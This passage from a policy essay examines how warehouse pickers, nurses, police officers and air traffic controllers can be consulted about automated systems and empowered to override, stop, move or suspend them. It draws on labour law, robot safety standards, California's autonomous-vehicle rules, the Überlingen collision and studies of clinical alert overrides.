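These powers don't fit safety problems very well. A works council in a private hospital could insist on an agreement about a sepsis alert because the alert logs which nurse dismissed it, even if the nurses are mainly worried about the number of false alerts. Works councils also have a say over health protection, but the company still decides whether to buy robots, and it can usually set the picking target unless the target affects pay or creates a health hazard.

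Some employers have agreed to more than the law requires. Agreements at Deutsche Telekom commit managers to consult the works council before buying new technology and to outline their digital plans for the next two years.

Most eligible German workplaces have no works council, but large ones often do, so councils cover about two in five private-sector employees. Public hospitals follow separate laws on staff representation, and the Act does not apply to church-run hospitals, which have their own arrangements. An agency picker is better placed, because she can vote in the warehouse's works council election if her assignment there lasts more than three months.

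### Who gets consulted, and what difference it makes

The OECD's finding that almost two-thirds of firms consult workers about management software is based on what mid-level managers said about their own firms. A manager could truthfully answer yes if the firm had held a single staff meeting after the software was already running. The same managers told the OECD that accountability was unclear, that they could not easily follow the software's logic, and that it did not protect workers' health well enough.

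In the survey, 55% of American firms but only 6% of European ones use software that monitors workers' conversations and messages, according to TUAC (2025), the unions' advisory body at the OECD. Works councils in several European countries can resist such software, so strong representation may explain some of the gap. But the figure for Japan is 8%, and Japan has nothing like German co-determination, so privacy law and management habits may explain much of the difference.

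Milanez (2025), in *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, studied consultation more directly, through an OECD laboratory experiment with workers in three German manufacturing firms. The researchers altered a simulated algorithmic management system to affect both productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council representatives agreed on a design that improved job quality and, in their view, kept the productivity gains.

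The productivity finding therefore rests on the participants' judgement. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, make the stronger claim that consultation "preserved productivity gains". Milanez calls for research with more participants, and in other industries and countries, to substantiate the results. People also find it easier to compromise over a simulation than over a system they must work with for years. The experiment shows that managers and workers who discuss a specific design can find changes that both sides like. This is encouraging, but it falls well short of showing that the gains from consultation cover its cost.

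### Whether a say prevents injuries

Research on worker representation and injuries is older and larger, but it mostly concerns mines and factories. Barry Reilly, Pierella Paci and Peter Holl (1995) used a 1990 survey to compare injury rates at British workplaces. The rate was roughly half as high where unions appointed all the workers' members of a joint safety committee as where managers alone made decisions about safety. Firms that accept such committees may be more careful to begin with, so the comparison doesn't show that the committees caused the whole difference.

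Alison Morantz (2013) found that between 1993 and 2010, unionised American coal mines had fewer deaths and serious traumatic injuries than non-union mines, but more injuries overall. The most likely explanation is that union miners report minor injuries more often. An assessor who looked only at total injuries would conclude that unions make mines more dangerous.

Ling Li, Shawn Rohlin and Perry Singleton (2022) compared injuries at American factories before and after votes on whether to form a union. Injuries that led to missed work or restricted duties became less common after the vote, whether or not the union won. Employers may improve safety when workers start to organise, either to win the vote or to avoid another one. If so, pressure from workers matters at least as much as formal representation.

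Together these studies make it likely that organised workers reduce serious injuries, and warehouses are similar enough to factories for this to be relevant to pickers. None of the studies tested giving workers a say over automated systems, and they can't show whether patients are safer when nurses help choose an alert.

### The nurses' contracts of 2026

American nurses have had to win their say one contract at a time. Nurses at three New York City hospital groups went on strike on 12 January 2026. About 10,500 of them, at Montefiore and Mount Sinai hospitals, approved new contracts a month later. *Nurses at Montefiore, Mount Sinai Hospital, and Mount Sinai Morningside and West* (2026), an announcement by their union, NYSNA, lists safeguards against AI "in all contracts for the first time". More than 4,200 nurses at NewYork-Presbyterian rejected a similar deal and stayed on strike longer.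 They later accepted a new one by 93%, according to union figures reported by WSWS (2026), a socialist site hostile to the union's leaders. The report did not include a count of the votes.

Other New York contracts show more clearly what such safeguards can be. NYSNA says those at NewYork-Presbyterian's Brooklyn Methodist hospital include "provisions to protect RN [registered nurse] clinical judgement". These protect nurses' bedside decisions more than they influence what the hospital buys. An earlier contract at Northwell's South Shore University Hospital lets nurses review AI before the hospital introduces it, which Kane, the union's executive director, calls a first for nurses' contracts in the state. A right to review is only consultation unless the hospital must act on the findings.

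Nurses at Munson Medical Center in Traverse City, Michigan, reached a deal on 3 June after a 20-hour bargaining session and later approved it. Keenan-Kurgan (2026) reported in *As nurses reach agreement with Munson Hospital* that AI had been one of the big issues throughout the talks. The Michigan Nurses Association announced "guardrails on AI and technology", while the hospital's chief nursing officer told Interlochen Public Radio (2026) that the deal offered "guardrails and education for new technology". The word "guardrails" suits both sides because it could mean anything from a training session to a veto.

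New York's safeguards soon led to a dispute. By July, Montefiore was planning to use software to replace 12 nurses who read patients' charts and persuaded insurers to pay for care that doctors had ordered. In NYSNA's *The Bronx Needs Real Nurses, Not AI!* (2026), a union leader called the plan a violation of the new contract, and a city council member urged the hospital to honour the contract by engaging in "meaningful discussion" of its AI plans. This is the union's account, and the hospital may read the clause differently. If discussion is all the contract requires, Montefiore could hold a meeting and then go ahead with the plan.

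### The Quality Jobs Act

The European Commission is preparing a law that could give workers across the EU a say over the automated systems they work with. The planned Quality Jobs Act would cover algorithmic management and AI at work, along with health and safety, subcontracting, training and enforcement, according to the European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026). That consultation of unions and employers ended on 28 September. Roxana Mînzatu, the commissioner responsible, hoped the Commission would adopt the proposal in early December, but it had not published one by 1 December. The European Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on a text, so workers are unlikely to benefit for some years.

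Unions want the law to apply before employers introduce a system. *Algorithmic management is already part of everyday working life* (2026), from Finunions, the Finnish unions' office in Brussels, calls for workers to have a say at that stage. The labour lawyers Aloisi and De Stefano argue that workers have no real influence if they hear about software only shortly before it is installed, and that collective bargaining should cover its design and introduction. They would also require employers to assess risks beforehand and suspend harmful systems. Employers would remain responsible for software they had bought, and developers would be accountable for its flaws.

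BusinessEurope, the main employers' federation, has opposed new legislation in this area, arguing that data protection, AI and safety laws already cover it. Existing law does cover a lot, but privacy law is mainly about personal data and, as Aloisi and De Stefano point out, a company can comply with it and still set an unreasonable target. The older duty to consult workers on safety would cover that target, but it is of little use to a picker if her employer can ignore what workers say and nobody enforces the duty.

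### Delay, jobs and empty consultation

In hospitals, the most serious objection to giving workers a say is that consultation takes time, and patients may die in the meantime. Suppose, using invented figures, that an effective sepsis alert would save three lives a month in a very large hospital. If the hospital installs one without consulting its nurses, there is a 60% chance that it works this well and a 40% chance that it saves nobody. Over five years, the alert would save 108 lives on average (0.6 × 3 × 60 months).

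Suppose a month of consultation raises the chance of success to 70%, because nurses notice that the protocol is unsafe for dialysis patients or that alerts arrive during medicine rounds. The average becomes about 124 lives, even though the alert starts a month late. An improvement of only one percentage point would make up for the lost month, while a six-month delay would need nearly seven.

The objection is therefore a good reason to set a deadline for consultation, but not to skip it. A hospital can also consult nurses without delay while it negotiates with the developer, or start with a few wards, as the researchers did in the large Saudi trial. In a warehouse, a late start mostly costs money, so there is less reason to hurry.

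Leaving workers out can also cause delay. In the 1990s the US Federal Aviation Administration bought STARS, a new radar display system for air traffic controllers, and planned to start using it in 1998. When controllers tried it in 1997, they objected that on-screen menus could cover the traffic they were watching. The agency had to redesign much of the software, and the full version did not reach its first major airport, Philadelphia, until 2002. The US Government Accountability Office listed the late involvement of controllers among the causes of the delay.

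German evidence on whether works councils hold back technology is mixed. Sabrina Genz, Lutz Bellmann and Britta Matthes (2019) found that workplaces with a council had less digital equipment on average, but that councils seemed to encourage it where many people did physically demanding work. This is roughly what one would expect if councils support machines that reduce physical strain but are wary of machines used to monitor workers.

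Another objection is that representatives protect jobs and call it safety. Sometimes they protect jobs openly, as when American dockworkers went on strike in 2024 and wanted limits on automated cranes mainly because the cranes replace people. At Montefiore the two motives are hard to separate. One of the nurses facing dismissal asked the hospital to "keep a licensed nurse on the final review", which would save jobs and might catch a mistaken refusal of surgery.

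Representatives' mixed motives are a reason to check their claims, just as a hospital should check a developer's claims about its own product. If a union calls an alert unsafe, managers can ask which patients the alert fails and look at the records. Holding separate meetings on safety and job losses would let nurses talk about redundancies without having to call a system dangerous.

The complaint that consultation is just for show usually comes from workers, and it is often fair. Jarkko Harju, Simon Jäger and Benjamin Schoefer (2021) studied a Finnish law that from 1991 gave workers a right to representation at the top of companies with at least 150 employees. The law improved job quality slightly at best, and productivity rose a little. This kind of representation seems to be cheap for employers, partly because it has so little effect.

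Some of the weakness comes from representatives' lack of knowledge. Hilpert, Sandulli and West (2025) looked at European Works Councils, which multinational companies inform and consult about matters affecting several countries. They found that the councils could make better use of their existing rights, and recommended a checklist of specific questions about digital technology. A representative who asks how many dialysis patients were in the test is more likely to learn something than one who asks "Is it safe?", who will probably be told that it is.

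Outsiders can fairly easily check whether a consultation was only for show. They need to know whether the hospital signed the contract before it first met the nurses, what the nurses proposed, and which proposals the managers accepted or rejected and why. If the meetings came after the signing and changed nothing, the nurses were probably right to call them a waste of time.

### A seat for people whom someone else employs

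None of these arrangements gives the traffic officer a say over Waymo's cars, because her union can bargain only with the city. At a rally of 800 workers in Brussels on 1 December, EFBWW, the European federation of building workers' unions, demanded that companies be made liable for their subcontractors. That could help an agency picker or a road worker whose employer is a subcontractor, but it would not help the officer, because no chain of contracts links her to Waymo.

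The obvious body to give her a say is the authority that lets the cars operate, because it can impose conditions on the company. A state could require the company, as a condition of every permit, to consult a panel of police officers, firefighters, ambulance crews and road workers. Their unions or colleagues should choose the members. Leaders of the emergency services already raise problems with regulators, but they are not the ones working in the road around the cars.

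The company would need to inform the panel before entering a new city and before releasing any software update that changes how its cars respond to hand signals, closed lanes or emergency vehicles. Panel members could test the update on a closed street. One officer would signal a car to stop while a colleague drove a van between the officer and the car, a situation close to the one behind Waymo's November recall. The company should release urgent fixes at once, and the panel should review them afterwards.

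If the panel objected, the company would have to reply in writing within, say, two weeks. The regulator would then settle any remaining dispute and publish its reasons, much as a conciliation board does in Germany. Giving the panel a veto would be hard to justify, because passengers and other road users are also affected. The company should pay for the panel members' time, since otherwise the city would be subsidising the safety testing of a private taxi service.

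Parts of this have precedents. In Sweden, unions appoint regional safety representatives who visit small workplaces where they are not employed. The European Union's 2004 framework for air traffic management named bodies representing professional staff among the groups to consult, along with airlines and manufacturers. Controllers could therefore comment on equipment that their own employers had not chosen. A police officer who has to stand in front of an automated car has at least as good a claim to be consulted about it.

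## The power to overrule or stop the machine

An officer needs a way to stop a driverless car that is rolling towards her. A seat on a panel might improve the next software update, but it doesn't help her at that moment. People often use "human control" as a single term for four powers, any of which a worker can have without the others. She may be able to disregard a system's output, stop a machine, move it out of the way, or suspend its use until somebody has dealt with a fault.

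A worker can overrule or stop the machine only if she has a signal that something is wrong, enough time to act, the necessary skill, a control that works, and permission to use it.

| Power | Signal | Time | Skill | Working control | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disregard an output | Evidence that it is wrong in this case | Usually minutes | Judging the case without the system | A way to carry on against the output | A protocol that allows it |
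| Stop a machine | Sight or sound of danger | Often under a second | Knowing what happens when it stops | A button within reach, or a hand signal the software detects | Authority to act without asking |
| Move it | Knowing that it is stuck and not just waiting | Seconds to minutes | Driving it or releasing its brakes | A steering wheel, a lever or a remote operator | Access to the machine |
| Suspend its use | A serious fault or a pattern of smaller ones | Hours or days | Reading the records | Another way to do the work | Authority over the deployer |

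Adam Hart, the nurse told to give fluid to a dialysis patient, needed only permission to overrule the system. The officer in the junction could already overrule the car, but her hand signal apparently stopped working once something blocked the car's view of her.

Having enough time is often the hardest requirement to meet. A picker who sees a robot arm swinging towards her may need a second to react and reach a button, during which an arm moving at one metre per second travels a metre. Engineers therefore make many stops automatic.

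### Automatic stops for robots

Industrial robots have two kinds of stop. A person triggers an *emergency stop*, usually with a red button, and resetting the button must not by itself restart the machine. A *protective stop* happens automatically when a sensor detects someone too close, and the robot may be able to resume once that person moves away.

*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which a laser scanner monitors two zones around a robot arm. As a person crosses the outer zone, the arm slows steadily, reaching half speed when she is halfway across. If she enters the inner zone, the arm stops.

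The inner zone has to be large enough for the arm to stop before she reaches it. ISO/TS 15066, an international technical specification from 2016, calculates the minimum distance by adding six lengths:

Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

Sh is how far the person moves while the system reacts and the robot stops. Sr is how far the robot moves before it starts braking, and Ss is how far it moves while braking. C allows for a hand or foot getting past the sensor's edge before the sensor detects it. Zd and Zr allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

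Suppose a picker walks towards an arm that is also moving towards her. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) cites a related standard, ISO 13855, which sets walking speed at 1.6 metres per second. Assume the system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the arm then takes 0.4 seconds to stop from full speed or 0.1 seconds from quarter speed.

| Part of the distance | Arm at 1 m/s | Arm at 0.25 m/s |
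|---|---|---|
| Sh, the person's movement | 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.80 m | 1.6 × 0.2 = 0.32 m |
| Sr, the arm before braking | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m | 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 m |
| Ss, the arm while braking | ½ × 1 × 0.4 = 0.20 m | ½ × 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.0125 m |
| C + Zd + Zr | 0.12 m | 0.12 m |
| Total | 1.22 m | about 0.48 m |

About two-thirds of the distance in the faster case comes from the picker's own walking, so the result depends heavily on how fast the engineers expect people to move. If she runs at three metres per second, she needs 1.92 metres. The allowances in the row above the total come from *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026), which calculates a distance of 0.35 metres for a small tabletop robot. This assumes people approach at only 0.8 metres per second. At the standard walking speed, the robot would need about 0.53 metres.

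Their robot also did not stop when someone came too close. It moved away as if a spring were pushing it, which may be useful but does not replace a guaranteed stop. With the original settings, it spent an average of 4.6 seconds inside the required distance in trials lasting just over a minute. The best settings cut this to half a second.

The distance formula became more binding last year, when the main robot safety standard, ISO 10218-2:2025, absorbed the earlier specification and put the calculation in a mandatory annex (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026, *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*). The installer must also give the user the robot's stopping distances and protect the safety settings from unauthorised changes. With those figures and a tape measure, a workers' representative can check whether the zone on the warehouse floor is big enough. The companion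 standard for robot manufacturers excludes mobile platforms, so the wheeled robots that bring shelves to pickers fall mainly under separate rules for driverless trucks.

Protecting the safety settings matters because stops cost money. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a factory trial in which the stop zone grew when the robot sped up and shrank when it slowed down. Even with this fairly efficient method, production took 11% longer than it would have without safety stops. A supervisor who is behind on orders would have a reason to shrink the zone.

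Stopping is also not always safe. A humanoid robot that loses power in mid-stride can fall on someone, and its stopping time depends on where it is in its step. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* therefore calculates the separation distance between robot and person from the longest stopping time measured, and adds the robot's walking speed to the person's.

Automatic stops can't replace the red emergency stop button either, because a picker might notice a leaking can or a colleague's trapped sleeve that a scanner measuring distance won't detect.

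### California's rules for driverless cars

A driverless taxi that has stopped across a street may block a fire engine, so first responders need the power to move it. In April 2026 California adopted rules that address this, which the California DMV describes in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The underlying statute, published by FindLaw, took effect on 1 July and applies to vehicles with no human operator on board.

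A fire engine's travel time is a useful yardstick. Under NFPA 1710, a widely used American standard, the crew should set off within 80 seconds of being alerted, and the first engine should arrive within 240 seconds, according to a summary by the firefighters' union (IAFF, 2022). The 240 seconds start when the engine sets off (City of Toronto, *NFPA Time Target Definitions*). The goal is to meet the target for 90% of calls (NFPA, *NBFD Fact Sheet*).

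Companies must answer their emergency phone line within 30 seconds, and an officer standing beside a car must be able to reach a remote operator through the car's voice link in the same time. The operator must be able to immobilise the car, move it as the officer directs or let her move it. Thirty seconds is an eighth of the engine's travel time. If a dispatcher calls while the crew is still getting ready, the wait may not delay the crew. A crew that finds its way blocked loses the 30 seconds plus the time it takes to clear the lane, which the statute does not limit. The 30-second limit will be hardest to meet when many cars stop at once, as in San Francisco's blackout of December 2025, when one call to Waymo was on hold for 53 minutes.

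Emergency officials can also order driverless cars to leave or avoid an area. The company then has two minutes, half the engine's travel time, to pass the instruction to its fleet, and the cars need more time after that to leave. If a dispatcher sends the order when she alerts the crew, and the crew takes the full 320 seconds to set off and arrive, the cars have at least 200 seconds to leave. If the captain sends it as the engine pulls away, they have at least 120 seconds. If the crew sends it on reaching the blocked street, the cars may not receive it until two minutes later.

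An earlier, stricter draft (California DMV, 2025) prohibited driverless cars from operating in the area until the agency that sent the message lifted the ban. After comments that this went beyond the statute, the department changed the definition to a duty to issue directions to the fleet, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. In its announcement, the department still describes a ban on entering the area and warns that violations may lead to permit restrictions. An explicit deadline for clearing the area would be better than leaving this to the regulator's discretion.

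The order is also only for emergencies, which California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines as sudden, unexpected occurrences. An officer at a planned parade or a crew doing scheduled roadworks probably can't use it. Officials must arrange access beforehand, and the company has 30 business days to give them the details.

The statute sets no time limit for manual override. Companies must train police and firefighters to use the override system and give them access to it in an emergency, but only in cars that have one. If a trained officer hypothetically needed one minute to get in and drive the car away, that would be a quarter of the engine's four-minute travel time. An untrained officer could easily use up all of it. An officer in Nashville did move a Waymo car that was blocking a junction, according to *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*. If a car has no manual controls,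 the crew depends on the remote operator or a tow truck. Heavy goods vehicles are exempt from the statute's requirements for voice links and override access, though they are the hardest vehicles to push aside.

A police officer can issue a notice that an autonomous car broke a traffic law, but she can't suspend the company's service. The company must send the notice to California's Department of Motor Vehicles within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as dangerous. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) points out that the notice carries no specified penalty and that police have no clear way to check whether the department received it.

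The department could previously only suspend or revoke a permit. Now it can also reduce the number of cars, limit their hours or roads, or require a human on board. Regulators are more likely to act when they can restrict a service without closing it, as with November's freeway ban on Waymo.

### The collision over Überlingen

These rules assume that a human on the scene should be able to overrule the machine. But 71 people died on the night of 1 July 2002 after a crew overruled one.

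A Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev and a DHL cargo Boeing were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A Swiss company controlled that airspace. One controller was handling two workstations while his colleague rested, a practice the company had tolerated for years, according to the Aviation Safety Network. He noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Swissinfo's *Crash report blames controller and Russian pilots* puts this instruction 43 seconds before the planes collided.

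Both aircraft carried TCAS, a system that tracks nearby aircraft by radio and predicts when they will come too close. When two aircraft both have it, their units coordinate so that one instructs its crew to climb and the other instructs its crew to descend. Seven seconds after the controller spoke, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

One of the Tupolev's crew pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb. Another replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, whose screen did not show TCAS orders, repeated his instruction. The Boeing's crew followed their TCAS order to descend and reported it by radio, but the controller did not take in the message. Both aircraft kept descending until they collided.

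FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the German investigators named two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew followed his instructions even after receiving a TCAS command to climb. The investigators also found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, so the crew had not simply disobeyed a clear rule. A near miss between two Japanese airliners 17 months earlier had also involved conflicting instructions from a controller and TCAS.

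The *Investigation Report* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident bureau, concluded that the only sensible procedure was for the crew to obey TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, immediately and then tell the controller. Checking with the controller first could use up the time needed to avoid a collision, and the system works only if crews everywhere follow it. International rules had already changed in the same direction in November 2003.

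The automatic order in this accident deserved priority for three reasons. TCAS had more recent altitude data than the controller's radar gave him. It had coordinated the two aircraft, so a human correction to either one would undo the plan for both. Finally, nobody had time to discuss what to do. A rule giving humans final authority would not have settled which human should decide, since a member of the Tupolev's crew had doubts about the controller's instruction.

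None of this supports a general rule that pilots should obey automation. On the 737 MAX, the pilots needed to stop MCAS. Even TCAS doesn't always take priority, since Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, makes an exception for dangers such as hitting the ground. Engineers also had to improve TCAS after Überlingen so that it reversed an order more reliably when the other aircraft was not complying.

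The BFU also recommended sending TCAS orders to controllers' screens. Some control centres now do this, so their controllers can see the order and know when to stay quiet.

### How often the worker has to be right

The difference between a picker at the red button and a controller facing TCAS can be put in a simple formula. Let *p* be the share of disagreements in which the worker is right and the system is wrong. Let W be the cost of a wrong override and M the cost of wrongly going along with the machine. On average, it is better to let the worker decide when

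p × M > (1 − p) × W, or p > W ÷ (W + M)

Suppose an unnecessary stop costs a warehouse $200 and failing to make a necessary one costs $100,000 in injuries. The picker's decision to stop is worth respecting if she is right once in 500 times. For an air traffic controller, wrongly overruling the machine and wrongly deferring to it can both cause a collision. The two mistakes are about equally bad, so he would have to be right more than half the time. He probably wouldn't be, because he has older data and can't see the TCAS order.

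Deployers can also change how much harm a mistaken override does. If a nurse holds the fluid and calls a doctor at once, a mistake delays treatment by a few minutes, whereas wrongly cancelling the treatment could kill the patient. She can therefore be wrong more often and still do more good than harm.

Hospitals have decades of data on overrides, though mostly of warnings to people prescribing medicines. Karen Nanji and colleagues (2018) studied three years of these alerts at a large American teaching hospital. Prescribers overrode 73% of the warnings about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs. Across all the types of alert studied, about 60% of overrides were appropriate. The rate was 96.5% for allergy warnings, which suggests that those warnings were poor, but only 2.2% for suggestions to change a drug because of a patient's weak kidneys.

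Bad overrides can hurt people. Adrian Wong and colleagues (2018) reviewed 2,448 overridden alerts in intensive care and judged 82% of the overrides appropriate. Possible or definite harm from a drug followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones. A hospital that treats all alerts alike will therefore either annoy staff with useless alerts or let them dismiss important ones too easily.

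The opposite mistake is to accept bad advice. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose with help from a chatbot. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into the chatbot's advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored 73%, while those who received sound advice scored 85%. All 44 doctors had been trained to use AI critically and were free to ignore the chatbot.

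Human correction helps most when the person is better at the task than the system. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The combination improved results when people alone outperformed the AI and worsened them when the AI alone was better. People who are good at a task are probably also better at judging when to trust the software, so a worker's right to override may need review whenever the software improves.

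Breast cancer screening provides clearer evidence about real disagreements between radiologists and software. Nora Eisemann and colleagues (2025) studied about 460,000 women in Germany, roughly half of whom had their scans read with AI support. When a radiologist judged a scan normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert prompted her to look again. These alerts led to about 540 recalls for further tests and 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists also pursued some scans that the software had rated normal, which led to about 1,900 recalls and 20 diagnoses.

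So the software was right far more often when it disagreed with the radiologists. But the formula doesn't imply that the radiologists should have given way. A missed cancer is so much worse than an unnecessary recall that finding one cancer for every 95 recalls may well be worth the anxiety and extra tests. The best arrangement let the radiologists and the software catch each other's mistakes.

A Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women used AI software to send most scans to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. Radiologists made the final decisions. Jessie Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women appearing between screenings, against 1.76 when two radiologists read every scan without AI. This met the trial's aim of showing that the new method was no worse. However, radiologists have quiet rooms and time to look, so these results are a poor guide to what a nurse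 can do between two patients.

### Human oversight in law

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green examines 41 such policies. He argues that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them and, worse, that their involvement can make a flawed system look acceptable. He proposes that before using an algorithm, a public agency should have to show evidence that the algorithm is suitable and that the planned oversight works. The agency's case would then go to public review.

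Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the best-known law of this type. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to disregard or reverse its outputs and halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to understand the system's limits and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. Like the Act's other high-risk duties, these requirements do not apply yet.

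Article 14 covers disregarding a system's outputs and stopping the machine, but not moving it. The duty of deployers to suspend a dangerous system is elsewhere in the Act. Article 14 also concerns the people a deployer assigns to oversee a system, so it doesn't cover a police officer who encounters one in the street.

Green's criticism still applies to much of this. The doctors in Pakistan knew about the risk of over-reliance and were still misled by bad advice. But his evidence is only a weak reason to remove oversight, since the German radiologists found cancers that the software had rated as normal. It is a reason to test oversight, which a hospital could do cheaply by slipping a few wrong alerts into a training exercise and counting how many the nurses catch.

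### Fading skills

Even people who oversee a system well at first may get worse at it. The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the easy parts of a job and leave operators to take over when something goes wrong, which is when the work is hardest. Operators need practice to do this well, but automation takes that practice away. People are also bad at watching a system that rarely fails. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the largest investment in training.

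Some skills fade more than others. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with the automation switched off. The pilots' hands-on flying was mostly sound, even when they had little recent practice, but they had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position and working out what to do next. If the same is true in hospitals, nurses who rely on alerts would still know how to take a pulse but might become slower to suspect sepsis.

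The most discussed recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before its introduction and 22.4% in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

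Other researchers suggested alternative explanations. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, pointed out that examinations in the study rose from 795 before the change to 1,382 after it, so tired or hurried doctors might have missed more. Even with the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, also below the earlier rate. Randomised trials usually find that such software raises detection, so something else had probably changed, perhaps workload or the mix of patients. The study makes deskilling a plausible cause of the drop but doesn't show how much deskilling contributed.

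Even so, regular practice is a sensible precaution. In 2013 the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable. A hospital could similarly have nurses assess patients before seeing the software's score, then compare the two. This would keep up the nurses' skills and show the hospital how often they and the software were each right.

### When workers should have each power

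A nurse should be able to disregard an output when she may have information the software lacks and a colleague can check her decision before it does serious harm. The hospital can limit this power by type of alert. Staff need not justify dismissing an allergy warning when such dismissals are almost always correct, but they might need a second opinion before dismissing a warning about kidneys. It makes sense to withhold the power only when a system has clearly outperformed people in that situation, there is no time for a check, and one person's override would disrupt everyone else's response. TCAS, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, meets those conditions, with exceptions for dangers it can't detect, but a sepsis alert doesn't. The power to override also means little if a nurse can lose her job for using it, which is why some American bills would protect clinicians who override software.

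Everyone who works near a machine should have the authority to stop it, provided that stopping leaves it safe. They should not have to justify a stop beforehand, but someone should check the machine before it restarts. Where a sudden halt would be dangerous, as with a humanoid robot in mid-stride or a taxi on a railway crossing, the stop control should first bring the machine to a safe position. There is reason to be more selective on public roads, where passers-by should not be able to halt a taxi for fun. In 2023 activists in California immobilised driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. Police officers, firefighters and road crews still need a stop signal that works reliably.

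The power to move a machine should be limited to people trained on that model, because a robot may be holding a raised load and a car can roll. Police and firefighters only need to be able to move a vehicle a short distance at low speed. If a company builds a vehicle that they can't move by hand, the company should have to clear the road itself within a fixed time, well under four minutes, measured from when the officer calls, not when somebody answers.

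Suspending a system affects the most people, including patients who may benefit from it, so workers should be able to start a suspension but not prolong it indefinitely. Under a similar rule in Sweden, if work poses an immediate and serious danger and the employer doesn't fix it, a safety representative can halt the work until the national work environment authority decides. When a fault is less urgent, a regulator or joint committee should decide by a set deadline whether to suspend the system. A hospital can also suspend only part of a system. After what happened to Hart's patient, nurses could have stopped following the automatic fluid rule for dialysis patients that same night while the sepsis alert stayed on.

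## Protection for workers who refuse, overrule or defer

If Adam Hart had given the dialysis patient the full dose of fluid and it had killed the patient, the hospital's records would have listed Hart as the person who gave it. If he had refused and the patient had died of sepsis, they would have shown that he broke the protocol and ignored his supervisor. Liz Ortega, a California legislator, calls this a "double bind" in Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575*.

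In 2023 the union National Nurses United surveyed 1,042 nurses, and 24% said an algorithm had prompted them to make choices they thought were bad for patients. Lisa Bannon reported in the Wall Street Journal that, of these nurses, 17% could override the algorithm, 34% needed permission from a doctor or supervisor, and 31% could not override it. The respondents may not be typical of all nurses.

Discipline can push a nurse towards the choice worse for her patient. Suppose that wrongly holding the fluid while she calls a doctor does one unit of harm, and wrongly giving it does nine. By the earlier formula, she should hold the fluid if there is more than a 10% chance that the alert is wrong (1 ÷ (1 + 9)). But suppose the hospital suspends nurses for nine days if they wrongly override an alert and for one day if they wrongly follow it. To protect her pay, she should then give the fluid unless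 she is more than 90% sure that the alert is wrong. Most nurses would put the patient first, but a hospital shouldn't penalize them for doing so.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the person working with it often takes the blame, even if she had little control over what happened. This protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. The title compares these workers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

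One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. When a light on the control panel went out, the operators thought the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. Other instruments suggested there was too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency supply, and about half the reactor core melted.

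The presidential commission that investigated the 1979 Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania found that the operators' actions had turned a minor fault into a serious accident. It also criticised their training, instructions and control room. Operators at an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer had made a similar mistake in 1977. One of the manufacturer's engineers had asked for new instructions to prevent a repeat, but the company had not sent them out. The Pennsylvania operators made the wrong decision, but people with more time and better information had made that mistake likely.

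Software can also make a worker's mistake look more careless. Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked American adults to act as jurors in the case of a radiologist who had missed a bleed in a patient's brain. About 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had worked without AI, 73% when AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed, and 50% when AI had missed it too. A clinician who worries about lawsuits therefore has a reason to go along with the software. Fewer jurors sided with the patient when they also learned how often the software raised false alarms, which is another reason to give clinicians that figure.

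### When it is fair to blame the worker

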